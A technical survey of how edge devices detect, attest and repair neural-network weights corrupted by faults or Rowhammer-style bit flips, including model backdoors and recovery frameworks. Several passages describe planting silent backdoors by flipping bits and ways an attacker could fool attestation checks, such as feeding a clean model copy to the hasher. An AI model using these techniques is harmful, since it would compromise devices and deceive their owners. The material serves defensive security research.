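At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, requiring three alarms before reacting cuts false alarms from 864 a day to one in about three years and delays the reaction by only a fifth of a second. However, the device now ignores passing faults, because each one corrupts a single answer and triggers a single alarm.

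The calculation also greatly underestimates false alarms, because successive inferences are not independent. Two camera frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so whatever caused a false alarm in one is usually still in view in the next. Suppose the overall rate is still 0.1%, but a false alarm is followed by another 90% of the time. The 864 daily alarms then come in about 86 bursts, averaging ten frames each. About 70 of these bursts last at least three frames, so the camera reports about 70 false alarms a day instead of one every three years.

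Missed detections can also repeat. A detection rate of 74% may mean that the detector has a 74% chance of catching each corrupted inference, or that it always detects 74% of attacks and never detects the rest. Waiting for more inferences helps only in the first case. Rahaman and colleagues' results do not show which is closer to the truth.

A better use of a behavioural alarm is to trigger a more exact test. If the device can read its weights, it can hash them, which causes almost no false alarms. At the 35 milliseconds per hash estimated earlier for ResNet-18, 864 extra hashes a day would take 30 seconds, and even 31,000 would take only 18 minutes. If the weights are secret, the device can run a few sensitive samples instead. Neither test would find a passing fault, but the device can repeat the inference to check for one.

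### Unusual but honest inputs

Snow, darkness or a dirty lens changes a network's activations even when every weight is correct. Rahaman and colleagues leave the effect of such changes on the BARE-AI detector to future work. They did test the detector on image collections and networks it had not learned from, and it classified 94.8% of cases correctly while missing 4.6% of attacks. If half the cases were clean, its false-alarm rate was about 6%, higher than on familiar images.

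DeepDyve gives more direct evidence. Its checker agreed with the main network on almost all the training images, but on new images agreement fell to between 76% and 99%, depending on the task. The new images came from the same collections as the training images, so agreement would probably fall further on less familiar ones, such as those from a camera in its first snowstorm. These disagreements would slow DeepDyve down but not cause false alarms.

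Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, describe a related detector that distinguishes hardware faults from inputs manipulated to deceive the network. The network's first layers run on a device and the rest on a server, where a classifier examines the intermediate results from the device. Across six versions of the system, the classifier never labelled a clean image as a hardware fault, but it labelled 0.4% to 15.7% of clean images as manipulated. The versions that sent more data from the device generally had fewer false alarms.

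This suggests that clean inputs look more like attacks on the input than like faults. However, each version's test included only about 250 clean images, and the simulated faults corrupted 0.4% to 10% of the values in a layer's output. A single flipped weight may be much harder to distinguish from normal variation. The classifier also increased computation by 27% to 35%, which a server can handle more easily than a camera can.

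Sensitive samples and Michscan avoid the problem because their test input never changes. The weather doesn't affect their results, except that Michscan's can vary with the chip's temperature.

### Backdoors that stay silent

*ROBBIN* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors through Rowhammer, describes a backdoor as dormant until its trigger appears, so a detector that monitors live inputs may find nothing unusual until then. Rahaman and colleagues tested BARE-AI against bit flips that damage accuracy, not against backdoors, so it is unknown whether it would detect a dormant one.

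When the trigger appears, DeepDyve's checker may well disagree with the main network, provided the developer trained the checker before the attack. The device then runs the main network again, but the backdoor is still in the weights, so the second run gives the attacker's answer again and the device accepts it.

A fixed test can find a dormant backdoor because it reacts to the altered weights and doesn't need the trigger. Three sensitive samples revealed the face recognizer's backdoor, which was triggered by a particular pair of glasses, although none of the samples was designed around the glasses. Using five recordings per check, Michscan detected all 400 backdoored models in its tests. Retraining had changed most of the weights in those models, which makes detection easier. But SOLEFLIP, an attack cited by Hommes and colleagues, plants a backdoor by flipping a single bit. Michscan detected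 all 100 single-bit changes tested in one small digit classifier, but Paul and Zuzak made those changes at random, not to plant backdoors.

As with a reference hash, both tests work only if the owner recorded the correct results before the attacker planted the backdoor.

STRIP, a runtime defence, blends each incoming image with clean ones and rejects it if the model's predictions stay unusually confident. It cannot catch the backdoor that Hommes and colleagues trigger with a physical fault, because the image contains no trigger. DeepDyve should help, because it runs the model again when a smaller checker model disagrees with it, and this backdoor is active only while the fault is present. The attacker would have to repeat the fault during the second run or choose an image on which the checker makes the same mistake.

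## Why should the cloud believe the device's report?

The server that repairs a model relies solely on the device to report damage, and software that can alter the model can often alter the rest of the device too. Such software could change the detector so that it never finds a mismatch, overwrite the reference values to match the corrupted weights, or block the alarm and report that the model is intact. *GPUBreach*, an attack that gave an ordinary program control of a whole computer, would have allowed any of these.

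Designers keep the checking code, the reference values and a secret key in a trusted component, a part of the device isolated from ordinary software. The trusted component uses the key to sign fresh reports on what the device is running. Engineers call this procedure remote attestation.

### Where to keep the detector and its key

The simplest place is memory on the processor chip, where RADAR keeps its reference values and Rowhammer, which flips bits in DRAM, has no effect. But software with enough privileges can usually write to on-chip memory as easily as to DRAM, so on-chip memory alone does not protect against an attacker who controls the operating system.

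Arm's TrustZone adds that protection by dividing a processor into a secure world and a normal world. The hardware stops normal-world software from accessing secure memory and lets it call secure code only at fixed entry points. The secure world easily holds keys and hashes, but it is too small for most models. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) used a microcontroller with 64 kilobytes of secure working memory, and *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure for larger Arm devices at 10 to 32 megabytes.

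TrustZone protects the detector only if the secure code has no exploitable flaws and the developer has configured TrustZone correctly. *SMARM+* (2026) cites practical attacks on TrustZone microcontrollers that exploited misconfiguration, badly divided peripherals or weak key storage. According to *PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025), most defences check the secure world only at boot and reveal little about its state afterwards. The paper proposes an agent inside the secure world that keeps measuring the code there, although an attacker with full control of that world could presumably disable the agent. On phones, the secure world often uses a reserved part of the same DRAM as other software, so isolation from that software does not by itself rule out Rowhammer.

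Many simple microcontrollers have no TrustZone at all. The Cortex-M3, the chip in the laser and satellite-image experiments, is one of them.

A separate safety processor, with its own memory and clock, can keep working when the main processor is compromised or has crashed. But it must read the weights directly, because if it gets them through the main operating system, a compromised system can supply a clean copy and keep using the altered one. A secure world has the same problem if it cannot identify which part of memory the network actually uses.

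### One attestation exchange

Suppose a server wants to know whether a camera still runs the approved model. The exchange has four steps:

1. The server sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The camera's trusted component reads the weights from the memory that the network computes with, and hashes them.
3. It signs the challenge, the model's version number and the hash with a private key that never leaves the trusted component.
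4. The server checks the signature with the matching public key, confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, and compares the hash with the reference value for that version.

Without the challenge, an attacker could record a good report before altering the model and replay it later. Any software on the camera could send the correct hash if the report were not signed. The server compares the hash with the reference values, so overwriting the copies on the camera does not affect the result.

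Signing is slow on a small chip. It took 230 milliseconds on the 110 MHz microcontroller that Kiri and colleagues used. If the device and server share a secret key, the device can use a much faster authentication code instead, but anyone who can check such a code can also forge one. This is a serious drawback when several parties need to verify the reports, but it matters much less when the developer's own server is the only verifier.

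### Old measurements and missing reports

Many devices already measure their software at boot, when each stage checks the next before starting it. Current mobile and edge platforms attest applications at load time, according to *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026). If the trusted component answers a new challenge by signing a hash it stored at boot, the report is fresh but, like any load-time check, misses later changes to the weights.

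Joia Neto and colleagues instead create a protected area inside the application, from which trusted code can measure the program while it runs. This had 10 to 50 times less overhead than calling a separate process, but it needs a memory-protection feature that Arm introduced only recently.

In vehicles, even the boot measurement may be incomplete. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) notes that a car's control units typically must start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, which is too little time to check a signature over all their firmware. The framework instead uses faster, probabilistic checks, and the more of them it runs, the more likely it is to find a change.

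Checks made only when the server requests them also leave gaps. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik point out in *ERASMUS* that malicious software can enter a device after one check and leave before the next, so they have the device measure itself on a schedule. Frequent measurement can cause problems on devices that control machinery. If nothing can interrupt the secure code while it runs, the operating system may lose track of time. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) fixes this by having the secure side correct the clock.

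An attacker who cannot forge a report can still block it. If the server assumes the model is intact whenever no alarm arrives, the attacker can hide the damage by blocking a single message. The device should therefore send signed reports at regular intervals even when nothing is wrong, and the server should treat a missing report as an alarm. AttestLLM applies the same rule inside the device, where a trusted timer stops the model if an expected response doesn't arrive.

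The server cannot tell a lost connection from a blocked report. If a camera reports every hour and one report in 100 fails to arrive for ordinary reasons, a server that acts on every missing report would raise a false alarm about every four days. Waiting for several missed reports would reduce false alarms, but it would also let a corrupted model run longer. A milder first response, such as ignoring the camera's results until it reports again, makes false alarms less disruptive.

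### Four designs and their tests

Researchers have built attestation for neural networks in different ways. *AttestLLM* protects models on phones, and *VECODI* protects models on microcontrollers. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025), also for microcontrollers, presents a pair of linked reports called tokens. *TrustSeed* (Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) checks a language model by its answer to a single unpredictable test.

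| Design | Tested on | Added time | Attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual tokens | Sound-anomaly detectors on a microcontroller | 27.8 ms per report, or up to six times the inference time with all options | None |
| AttestLLM | Six language models on an eight-core Arm board | 8.3% (8-bit weights) or 9.3% (4-bit) | Retraining some or all layers |
| TrustSeed | Three language models on two Jetson boards and a workstation | Slightly more than one inference per report | Bit flips and two types of backdoor |
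| VECODI | A small quantized image classifier on a microcontroller | 0.83 ms per inference, plus 230 ms for the signature | Forbidden memory access; replayed, excess and forged requests |

The added times are not directly comparable, because some apply to every inference and others only to each report.

### Separate tokens for the device and the model

In the Brussels design, a key from the chip's manufacturer signs a token that identifies the device and its firmware. A different key, usually from the device's manufacturer, signs a second token that contains the model's version, source and hash. The model token also includes a hash of the device token, so an attacker cannot pair a good model token from one sensor with another sensor's device token. Keeping the tokens separate lets developers describe a model without changing the chip vendor's security firmware.

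The 27.8-millisecond figure applies when the device copies a model hash stored at the factory into each token. That hash identifies the model the manufacturer installed, but it would stay the same after a bit flip in the model. To detect a change, the device has to hash the model again when the challenge arrives, which is slower. It includes a fresh number in the hash so that an old result can't be reused.

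Even then, there seems to be a gap, because the ordinary application holds the model and passes it to the secure side for hashing in 12-kilobyte pieces. An attacker who took over the application could pass pieces of a clean copy instead. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* analyses replay, impersonation and message tampering in theory but includes no attack experiments.

### Watermarks in a language model

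Zhang and colleagues designed AttestLLM to stop resellers from replacing the language model that a vendor installed on a device. Before delivery, the vendor adjusts each layer slightly so that its outputs for certain secret inputs contain a hidden watermark of about 20 bits. The changes reduced the models' average accuracy by no more than 0.15%.

Each time the model generates f tokens (words or parts of words), the trusted component copies a few randomly chosen layers into protected memory. It runs the secret inputs through each layer and stops the model if any bit of the pattern is wrong. The tests used f = 100. TrustZone's memory is too small for this, so the trusted component runs in an isolated virtual machine with 512 megabytes of memory. Running the whole model in protected memory would have increased the time per token by 473% to 626%.

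Checking only a few layers leaves a chance of missing the altered ones. If a model has L layers, an attacker alters t of them and the device checks k, the chance that one round misses them all is

p = C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 36 layers, four of them altered and four checked, p is 35,960 / 58,905, or 0.61. Over ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens, it falls to about 0.007.

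A bit-flip attack may alter only one layer. In that case, one round misses the change with probability 32/36, or 0.89, and ten rounds still miss it 31% of the time. Reducing that chance below 1% would take 40 rounds, or 4,000 tokens.

The formula also assumes that an altered layer always fails its check. This held when Zhang and colleagues retrained four layers of a model and when they retrained all 32. They did not test bit flips, though, and a single flipped weight might well leave all of a layer's watermark bits correct, since 85% of the bits were still correct even after they retrained every layer.

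AttestLLM also monitors the memory pages that hold the model and blocks the model if software modifies them. Rowhammer changes bits without writing to those pages, so the monitor would probably not detect it. This makes AttestLLM better suited to detecting a replaced model than a damaged one. The design also assumes the operating system is trustworthy, so its threat model excludes the strongest potential attacker.

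### A random change and one inference

If the test inputs are fixed, an attacker with a clean copy of the model can prepare the answers in advance. TrustSeed, by Alsharkawy and colleagues, addresses this weakness. The server sends an input and a secret random number, the seed, to the device's trusted component, which uses the seed to select weights and temporarily changes them. The device runs the changed model once, and the trusted component hashes and signs the last hidden layer's values together with the output probabilities. The server makes the same changes to the golden copy, runs it on the same input, and compares the hashes. The trusted component then reverses the changes on the device.

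Changing about 700 weights altered at least 30% of the output bits in all 1,000 trials, which makes answers prepared for the original model useless. Changing more weights had little additional effect.

TrustSeed detected every attack in which Alsharkawy and colleagues chose the bit flips to do the most damage, including a single flip that ruined GPT-2 Medium and three flips that reduced RoBERTa, a text classifier, to chance accuracy. When they instead flipped the top bit of one random weight, TrustSeed detected the change only about 70% of the time, and detection took seven flips to reach 100%. The abstract therefore overstates the results when it says that TrustSeed reliably detects single-bit changes.

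Some misses may occur because a short input doesn't use the whole model. A language model looks up stored values only for the words it receives, so a flip in another word's values may have no effect. Repeating the test with different inputs should help, but less than if each test had an independent 70% chance of success.

TrustSeed was 7 to 30 times faster than hashing the whole model on the Jetson boards and up to 127 times faster on the workstation. Its advantage over a tree hash like ModelShield's might be much smaller. An intact model that uses floating-point arithmetic could fail the test, because the results can differ slightly between processors. Alsharkawy and colleagues give no false-alarm rate.

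An attacker could also keep a clean copy next to the altered model, copy the temporary changes into it and run the test on that. Alsharkawy and colleagues argue that this would take too long and miss the deadline, but they did not try the attack. The attacker would have to find 700 changed weights among hundreds of millions, which means reading both copies before starting the inference. One inference reads most of the weights once, so reading both copies first might make the forged answer take about three times as long as an honest one. A timer in the trusted component could easily detect that delay, but a server across a mobile network might be unable to distinguish it from a slow connection.

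### Proof that an answer came from the approved model

Hashing the weights shows what the device holds in memory, but not what produced a particular answer. VECODI provides a proof of execution, which is evidence about the answer. The secure world first hashes the inference program and the model, compares the result with a stored value, and locks their memory against ordinary software. For each request, it switches off interrupts so that no other program can run, then starts the inference program, which reads the camera and runs the network. It then locks the memory again and signs the answer together with the identity of the program and model and a counter that prevents replays.

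The inference program never runs inside the secure world, so a bug in it cannot expose the keys. Keeping it outside also reduced the secure code from 34,865 lines to 1,523. Kiri and colleagues tried to read the protected memory, overwrite the protected program, replay an old request, exceed the permitted number of inferences and substitute a different model identifier. The device blocked every attempt, but they tested each type only once.

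VECODI's threat model excludes denial of service and physical attacks, such as the laser and electromagnetic faults described earlier. VECODI hashes the model when it locks the memory, not before each inference. If radiation or a laser flips a bit after that, the device will sign wrong answers as genuine. Setting up the protected memory again before every inference would narrow this gap and take about 80 milliseconds, or 7% of the inference time. VECODI also switches off interrupts, so the device cannot react to anything else during the 1.16 seconds an inference takes.

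### The case against a central verifier

All attestation to a server depends on that server. In *SAFEd*, Visintin and Conti (2019) called the central verifier a single point of failure. The revised version of *LiteAtt* repeats this objection and adds that each check must wait for a round trip to the server and that someone must maintain reference values for every device.

In *LiteAtt* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026), each microcontroller checks its own firmware with a small neural network. The network runs in the TrustZone secure world and classifies the firmware as normal or abnormal from the contents of working memory. This took 1.29 milliseconds in the first version. In the revised version, two devices exchange signed results as they connect, which takes 26 to 295 milliseconds depending on the board.

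LiteAtt checks the changing memory of running firmware, for which no single correct hash exists. Its overall accuracy was 99.42%, but it misjudged about 5% of the cases in one of its two classes. Model weights normally stay fixed, so a hash is simpler and more accurate for them. Exchanging verdicts during the connection handshake also needs care, because Sardar (2026) reports a high-severity flaw in every implementation examined that combined attestation with the handshake of TLS, the standard protocol for secure connections. LiteAtt uses its own protocol, so this finding doesn't show that LiteAtt has the flaw.

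The objections to a central verifier are weaker when the server's main job is repair. The detector runs on the device and can stop the model immediately, so the round trip delays only the report. Repair requires the developer to keep a golden copy and track versions anyway. Several servers can share verification, which reduces the risk from a single failure, and *ESAU* (2026) proposes attesting large groups of devices through a cloud intermediary that the devices don't have to trust. A server can also detect that hundreds of cameras failed in the same hour, which a single device cannot do.

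LiteAtt's argument is stronger for devices that are rarely connected or must decide within milliseconds whether to trust a neighbour. These devices can act on local verdicts and send signed reports to the server when they next connect.

### Reference values for updated models

If a developer updates a model but sets the wrong reference hash, an intact model will look corrupted. Updates reach devices at different times, so the server has to accept both the old and the new hash for a while and know which version each device should have. Once a device has switched, the server should reject the old hash from that device. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an older model with a known weakness and still pass the check.

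On the device, the weights and the reference value have to change together. The Brussels design builds the model into a signed firmware image. A new image stays in a second storage slot until the next restart, when the boot code checks its signature and copies it into the active slot. The second slot halves the space available for the model, from 1,282 to 641 kilobytes.

The four designs differ in how much work an update takes. TrustSeed's server only needs the new golden copy, because the device stores no reference value. VECODI needs a new hash in the secure world. AttestLLM needs the most work, because the vendor has to embed new watermarks in every layer.

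Fine-tuning on the device is harder because the developer never had a copy of the result. The trusted component can instead attest the training by signing a statement that a known program, starting from weights with an approved hash, produced weights with a new hash. The server can then accept the new hash and use it as the starting point for the next update. *PAL*M* (2026) develops this kind of attestation for large generative models. On a small device, the trusted component would have to protect the weights throughout training.

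A simpler option is to leave the original weights unchanged and store what the device learns in an adapter, a small additional set of weights. The original reference value then stays valid, and only the adapter needs a new one. The server cannot tell from a hash whether an adapter is harmless, so it may also need to test the model's answers. AttestLLM treats any added adapter as an attack and would block it.

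### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for products with digital elements, including connected cameras, sensors and phones. It does not apply to cars, which have their own EU rules. Annex I, Part I, point 2(f) requires products to protect the integrity of data, commands, programs and configuration against changes the user has not authorised, "and report on corruptions" (text reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu).

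Model weights plausibly count as data or as part of a program, so a device that detects altered weights and signs a report would fit the wording of point 2(f) well. However, point 2(f) doesn't mention attestation or trusted components, or specify who should receive the report. It also doesn't treat a change authorised by the user as a violation, so a system that blocks every model the vendor has not approved goes further than point 2(f) requires.

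This requirement applies from 11 December 2027, the main date given in Morrison & Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026). Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, written in December 2026, still gave December 2027 as the start of the main duties.

Separately, since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those affecting older products. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within one month for an incident. A random bit flip in one camera would hardly qualify, but an attack that exploits the same flaw to alter models across a fleet probably would. The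 deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, so signed reports from devices could make them start much earlier.

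## How does the cloud repair the model on a compromised device?

Once a signed report shows that a device's weights have changed, the server has to choose a repair and get it installed. The choice is usually easy, but installation can be hard because the attacker may control the software that normally downloads and installs repairs.

### Reload, patch or retrain

The cloud can undo a bit flip because the developer's golden copy still has the original weights. Copying back the 5 that has become −123 on the device restores the original accuracy, and the old reference values stay valid. The cloud can send the whole model (a reload) or only the blocks whose hashes are wrong (a patch). If the device hashes ResNet-18's 11.7 megabytes of weights in blocks of 4,096 bytes, a patch for one flipped bit replaces one of about 2,900 blocks. The device should hash the whole model again after a patch, since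 the attack may have continued.

Restarting the application doesn't always reload the model from flash. Linux keeps recently read files in spare DRAM, so a restarted program may get the same damaged copy. Abumandour and colleagues list three attacks, including DeepHammer, that place these cached pages on weak memory. The device has to discard the cached pages or reboot to read the file from flash again.

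The device can send the altered bytes to the server before overwriting them, and the server compares them with the golden copy. Flips in the top bits of small weights suggest a gradient-guided attack, and flips concentrated in the biases suggest CoarseHammer. If a flip returns at the same physical address after every reload, either the memory cell is defective or an attacker keeps flipping the same weak cell. Testing that memory with all other programs stopped should tell the two apart.

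| What the server finds | Suitable repair |
|---|---|
| Flipped weights in DRAM, intact file in flash | Reload from flash, or patch |
| Damaged or replaced file in flash | Send the golden copy |
| A golden copy that is itself bad | Requantize from a clean high-precision version, or retrain |
| Memory cells that always give the wrong value | Stop using those cells, or retrain around them |
| A good model that the same attack keeps ruining | Remove or isolate the attacker, and consider a model that is harder to ruin |

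Further training is a poor substitute for a reload. Abumandour and colleagues kept training six classifiers for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) while their attack flipped up to four bits at the start of each epoch. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 regained some accuracy between flips, but their average accuracy still fell from about 95% to 16% and from about 96% to 25%. The other four models fell to random guessing in every run. A reload after each attack would have undone all the flips. Because the attack recurred every epoch, the test doesn't show how well training would repair a single attack.

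Reloading the model doesn't help when a memory cell is permanently faulty, because the cell gives the same wrong value again. An operating system can usually stop using the affected page of memory, and on a microcontroller the developer can move the layer elsewhere. If there is no spare memory, the developer can hold the weight at the value the device will read and train the other weights to compensate. But every device has different faults, so each would need its own model and its own reference value. That effort makes sense mainly for equipment nobody can replace, such as a satellite.

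Retraining can also produce a model that resists attack better. According to Abumandour and colleagues, storing each of ResNet-20's weights in a single bit raises the average number of flips a gradient-guided attack needs from 28 to 541. However, in *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang cite an accuracy loss of about 4.1% for one such method. One-bit weights also leave the high-precision tensors unchanged, so CoarseHammer can still target them. Retraining Aegis, the defence with several exits, on CoarseHammer's own flips raised the median number of flips the attack needed from six to ten, but the attack still succeeded in 99% of runs.

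### What computing new weights involves

*QNNRepair* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2023) corrects a quantized model that lost accuracy when converted to integers. The method needs the original high-precision model, the quantized model and a set of test images. An image counts as a failure if the two models classify it differently.

QNNRepair first looks for the neurons most likely to be responsible, using a technique that programmers use to find faulty lines of code. For each image, it records whether a neuron is on (has a positive output) in one model and off in the other. A neuron that disagrees mostly on failing images is suspicious. Song and colleagues try seven scoring formulas, including DStar, which in its common form is

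score = (failing images with disagreement)² / (passing images with disagreement + failing images without it)

Suppose there are 10 failing and 90 passing images. A neuron that disagrees on 8 failing and 5 passing images scores 64 / (5 + 2), or about 9. If it disagreed on 40 passing images instead, it would score only 1.5, because disagreement would be a weak sign of failure.

Next, a commercial optimization program called Gurobi calculates new weights for the highest-ranked neurons. It searches for the smallest changes that switch each neuron back to its state in the high-precision model. For example, a neuron with weights of 5 and −13 and inputs of 10 and 4 has a sum of 50 − 52 = −2, so it is off. If it should be on, raising the first weight from 5 to 6 changes the sum to 60 − 52 = 8 and turns it on. QNNRepair then tests the new model and moves on to other neurons if accuracy is still too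 low.

Song and colleagues report that QNNRepair achieves 24% higher accuracy than SQuant, which quantizes a model without data. QNNRepair should do better because it uses test images. Its published constraints cover only inputs on which the neuron behaves differently in the two models. A change that corrects the results for those inputs could make others worse, so the final test on separate images is essential.

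All of this is far too much computation for a camera, and it is also the wrong way to repair a bit flip. Undoing the flip from 5 to −123 requires changing one weight by 128, but QNNRepair minimizes the largest change to any weight, so it would tend to adjust many weights slightly and leave the damaged one nearly as it was. A server that has the high-precision model can instead quantize it again with the same settings to recover the 5.

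### Delivering the repair

An attacker who takes over the repair channel can replace the model on every device at once, so each device has to check what it receives. A safe delivery has five steps:

1. The developer signs a manifest, a small file that gives the model's hash, size, version number and intended type of device.
2. The device downloads the manifest and the model into a spare storage slot, without touching the slot in use.
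3. Trusted code checks the signature, the device type and the version number, then hashes the downloaded model and compares the result with the manifest.
4. The device switches to the new slot and to the matching reference values in a single step, so that a power failure cannot leave it with one but not the other.
5. The device loads the model, hashes the weights in working memory, runs a few test inputs with known answers and resumes service.

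If the last step fails after an ordinary update, the device can go back to the old slot. After an attack, the old slot may hold the corrupted model, so the device should stay in its fallback mode instead.

To keep an attacker from reinstalling an older model, the device must refuse lower version numbers. It must still accept an equal number so that the server can replace a damaged version 7 with a clean copy. A developer who wants to go back to older weights can sign them again as version 8.

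None of these checks helps if someone steals the signing key. The Update Framework, an open specification for software updates, limits the damage by dividing the signing among several keys, some of which stay offline. It also uses signed timestamps that soon expire, so a device can tell when someone is withholding updates. Uptane adapts the scheme to cars. The SUIT working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has specified what a manifest for small devices should contain, including a sequence number that lets the device refuse old versions.

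### Forcing a repair on a device that resists

Malicious software that controls a device can ignore the manifest, delete the download and refuse to restart. *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things* (Xu, Huber and colleagues, 2019) presents CIDER, a recovery system designed for this case. CIDER is meant to let a server make a device run any software the server chooses within a fixed time, even if an attacker fully controls the device's firmware.

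CIDER's recovery code runs after a reset, before any other software. It hashes the installed firmware and sends the signed hash to the server. If the server approves, the device starts the firmware. If not, the recovery code downloads and installs a replacement. Xu and colleagues call this gated boot. Before the firmware starts, the recovery code closes a latch, a hardware lock that only a reset can open, so that the firmware cannot alter the recovery code.

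An authenticated watchdog timer triggers the reset. Many devices have an ordinary watchdog timer, which restarts them if the software stops responding, but malicious software can keep postponing the restart. CIDER's timer postpones the restart only if it receives a deferral ticket, a message signed by the server that contains a fresh random number and the extra time allowed. To force a repair, the server stops issuing tickets and waits for the timer to run out.

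Contacting the server at every start would be slow, so healthy firmware can fetch a boot ticket in advance that lets the device start once without a connection. This ticket can also keep malicious software running longer. With a one-day timer, malicious software that has just obtained both kinds of ticket could run for a day, use its boot ticket to survive the reset, and run for another day before the recovery code replaces it. The server can reduce this time by setting a shorter timer.

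Xu and colleagues built CIDER on three boards that cost about $15 to $240, with a separate timer chip that costs less than $3. The table shows how long each board took to start its firmware:

| Board | Without CIDER | With a boot ticket | Without a ticket | With a 4-kilobyte patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBoard Edge | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 6.42 s | 15.6 s |
| Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 8.61 s | 20.8 s |
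| Nucleo-L476RG (microcontroller) | 0.01 s | 4.35 s | 17.5 s | 30.2 s |

Fetching a deferral ticket every minute slowed other programs by less than 1%. These tests measured speed and compatibility with existing software. Xu and colleagues assessed security through analysis and did not attack the system.

CIDER relies on the server to detect that something is wrong. Its ticket requests help little with this, because they rely on a hash taken at start-up. A runtime check of the weights could fill this gap if the server issued a deferral ticket only after receiving a fresh, signed hash of the model. The developer also has to add the model file to what gated boot verifies, because the basic hash covers only the first program of the firmware.

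### Recovery on a cheap microcontroller

Many small chips lack hardware latches, and a separate timer can be as complex as the device it protects. In *The Lazarus Effect*, Huber, Hristozov and colleagues (2020) implemented both in software inside the TrustZone secure world of a 96 MHz Cortex-M33. Their timer uses the chip's ordinary watchdog, which can count for a few minutes at most. If the watchdog's limit is one minute and the server requests a ten-minute timer, the secure code restarts the watchdog ten times and then lets it expire.

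The Lazarus system also stops attacks meant to prevent repair. Malicious software could wear out the flash by writing to it constantly, or put the chip into a deep sleep that stops the watchdog timer. Ordinary software therefore has to request flash writes and power changes from the secure world, which limits the number of writes and blocks any sleep mode that would stop the timer.

Updates follow much the same path as the delivery described above. Ordinary software can place an update in a staging area, but only the recovery code can install it, after checking its signature and version number at the next reset. If the staging area holds no valid update, a separate downloader contacts the server. Because the downloader processes data from the internet, Lazarus treats it as untrusted and runs it outside the secure world.

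Repairing the recovery code itself changes the device's identity keys, because the chip derives them partly from a hash of that code. The server would then no longer recognize the device. Huber and colleagues therefore add a secret that the device and server share from the start, which the updated code uses to prove that it runs on the same device.

Lazarus assumes that the core recovery code has no exploitable flaws and that nobody can block the network for long. *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus* (2024) challenges both assumptions. It reports that attackers can make devices unavailable by manipulating the tickets, or prevent recovery altogether by exploiting a weakness in the trusted firmware. Under a network attack, Lazarus devices were available only 1.66% of the time, or about 24 minutes a day. The paper adds a mode that checks whether an outage comes from a network fault or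 an attack on the device, and a minimal application that keeps the device usable in the meantime. Availability rose to 99.95%, but this figure counts time in the minimal application as normal uptime, even though a camera in that state might record video without recognizing anything in it.

### Holding the device until the server answers

A device under CIDER or Lazarus can keep running malicious software until the timer expires. *TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) checks in much more often and stops the application each time. A timer in the secure world interrupts the application, every five seconds in the prototype. The secure world then sends the server a signed report and keeps control of the processor until it receives a signed reply. If no reply comes, it sends the report again. The application resumes only with the server's approval, and if the server orders a repair,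 the secure world carries it out first. Restarting the device doesn't help an attacker, because the secure world runs first and goes back to sending the report.

The report contains a hash of the program and a log of the jumps the program made between instructions. In one test, Caulfield and colleagues exploited a planted flaw to trap a sensor program in an endless loop. The log contained the illegal jump, and the server started the repair. A flipped weight would not normally show up in this log, because a network runs nearly the same instructions whatever its weights are. The program hash could cover weights stored with the code in flash, but TRACES computes it only once, before the application starts. To protect a model, the developer would have to add a runtime hash of the weights to the report.

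The prototype can take a bad model out of service by freezing the device, disabling the application or erasing it, but it does not replace the model with a good one. Caulfield and colleagues describe software updates as another possible repair but did not implement them.

TRACES added 12.5 to 268 milliseconds to each run of the test programs, with the server connected by a cable. On a mobile network with a round trip of 0.2 seconds, sending a report every five seconds would pause the application for at least 4% of the time, and a lost connection would stop it completely. A looser version lets the application continue until the next report is due, which gives malicious software one more interval to act.

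NIST's firmware guidelines (SP 800-193 in the final version) call for protection, detection and recovery. None of the three systems does all of this for a neural network without additions:

| | CIDER | Lazarus | TRACES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Hardware latches lock the recovery code and keys | The secure world locks the recovery code and controls flash, power and the timer | The secure world holds the key, the report and the timer |
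| Detection | Hash at start-up; the rest is up to the server | Same as CIDER | Program hash and log of jumps |
| Recovery | Forced reset, then a new download | Same as CIDER | Freeze, disable or erase; updates possible but not built |
| If the server is unreachable | Wait, or run a protected safe mode | Keep trying to reach it | Stay stopped, or run until the next report in the looser version |

Xu and colleagues give the example of an elevator with a safe mode that keeps it running without remote diagnostics. A vehicle or door lock needs a similar mode, but a sensor that only sends data to the server can wait for repair with little harm.

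For chips without TrustZone, *Verify and Revive* (Ammar and Crispo, 2020) uses verified software to isolate memory and to prove to the server that a device has erased or updated its program. The proof confirms that a repair took place, but it cannot by itself make an uncooperative device carry one out.

### When the attack returns after a reload

The three recovery systems deal with malicious software that controls a device. A Rowhammer attacker may instead be an ordinary program that never touches the firmware, and it can damage a clean copy of the model as easily as the old one.

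In CoarseHammer, the attacker finds weak memory once, then arranges for the operating system to give it to the victim whenever the model loads. When the victim's program exits, the attacker takes the memory back and keeps it for the next load. In 16,500 trials of this step, every chosen page ended up in the intended place and the attacker recovered it afterward. The whole attack takes about half a minute, so a reloaded model might stay clean no longer than that. A reload can even help the attacker by giving them another chance to put the biases on weak memory.

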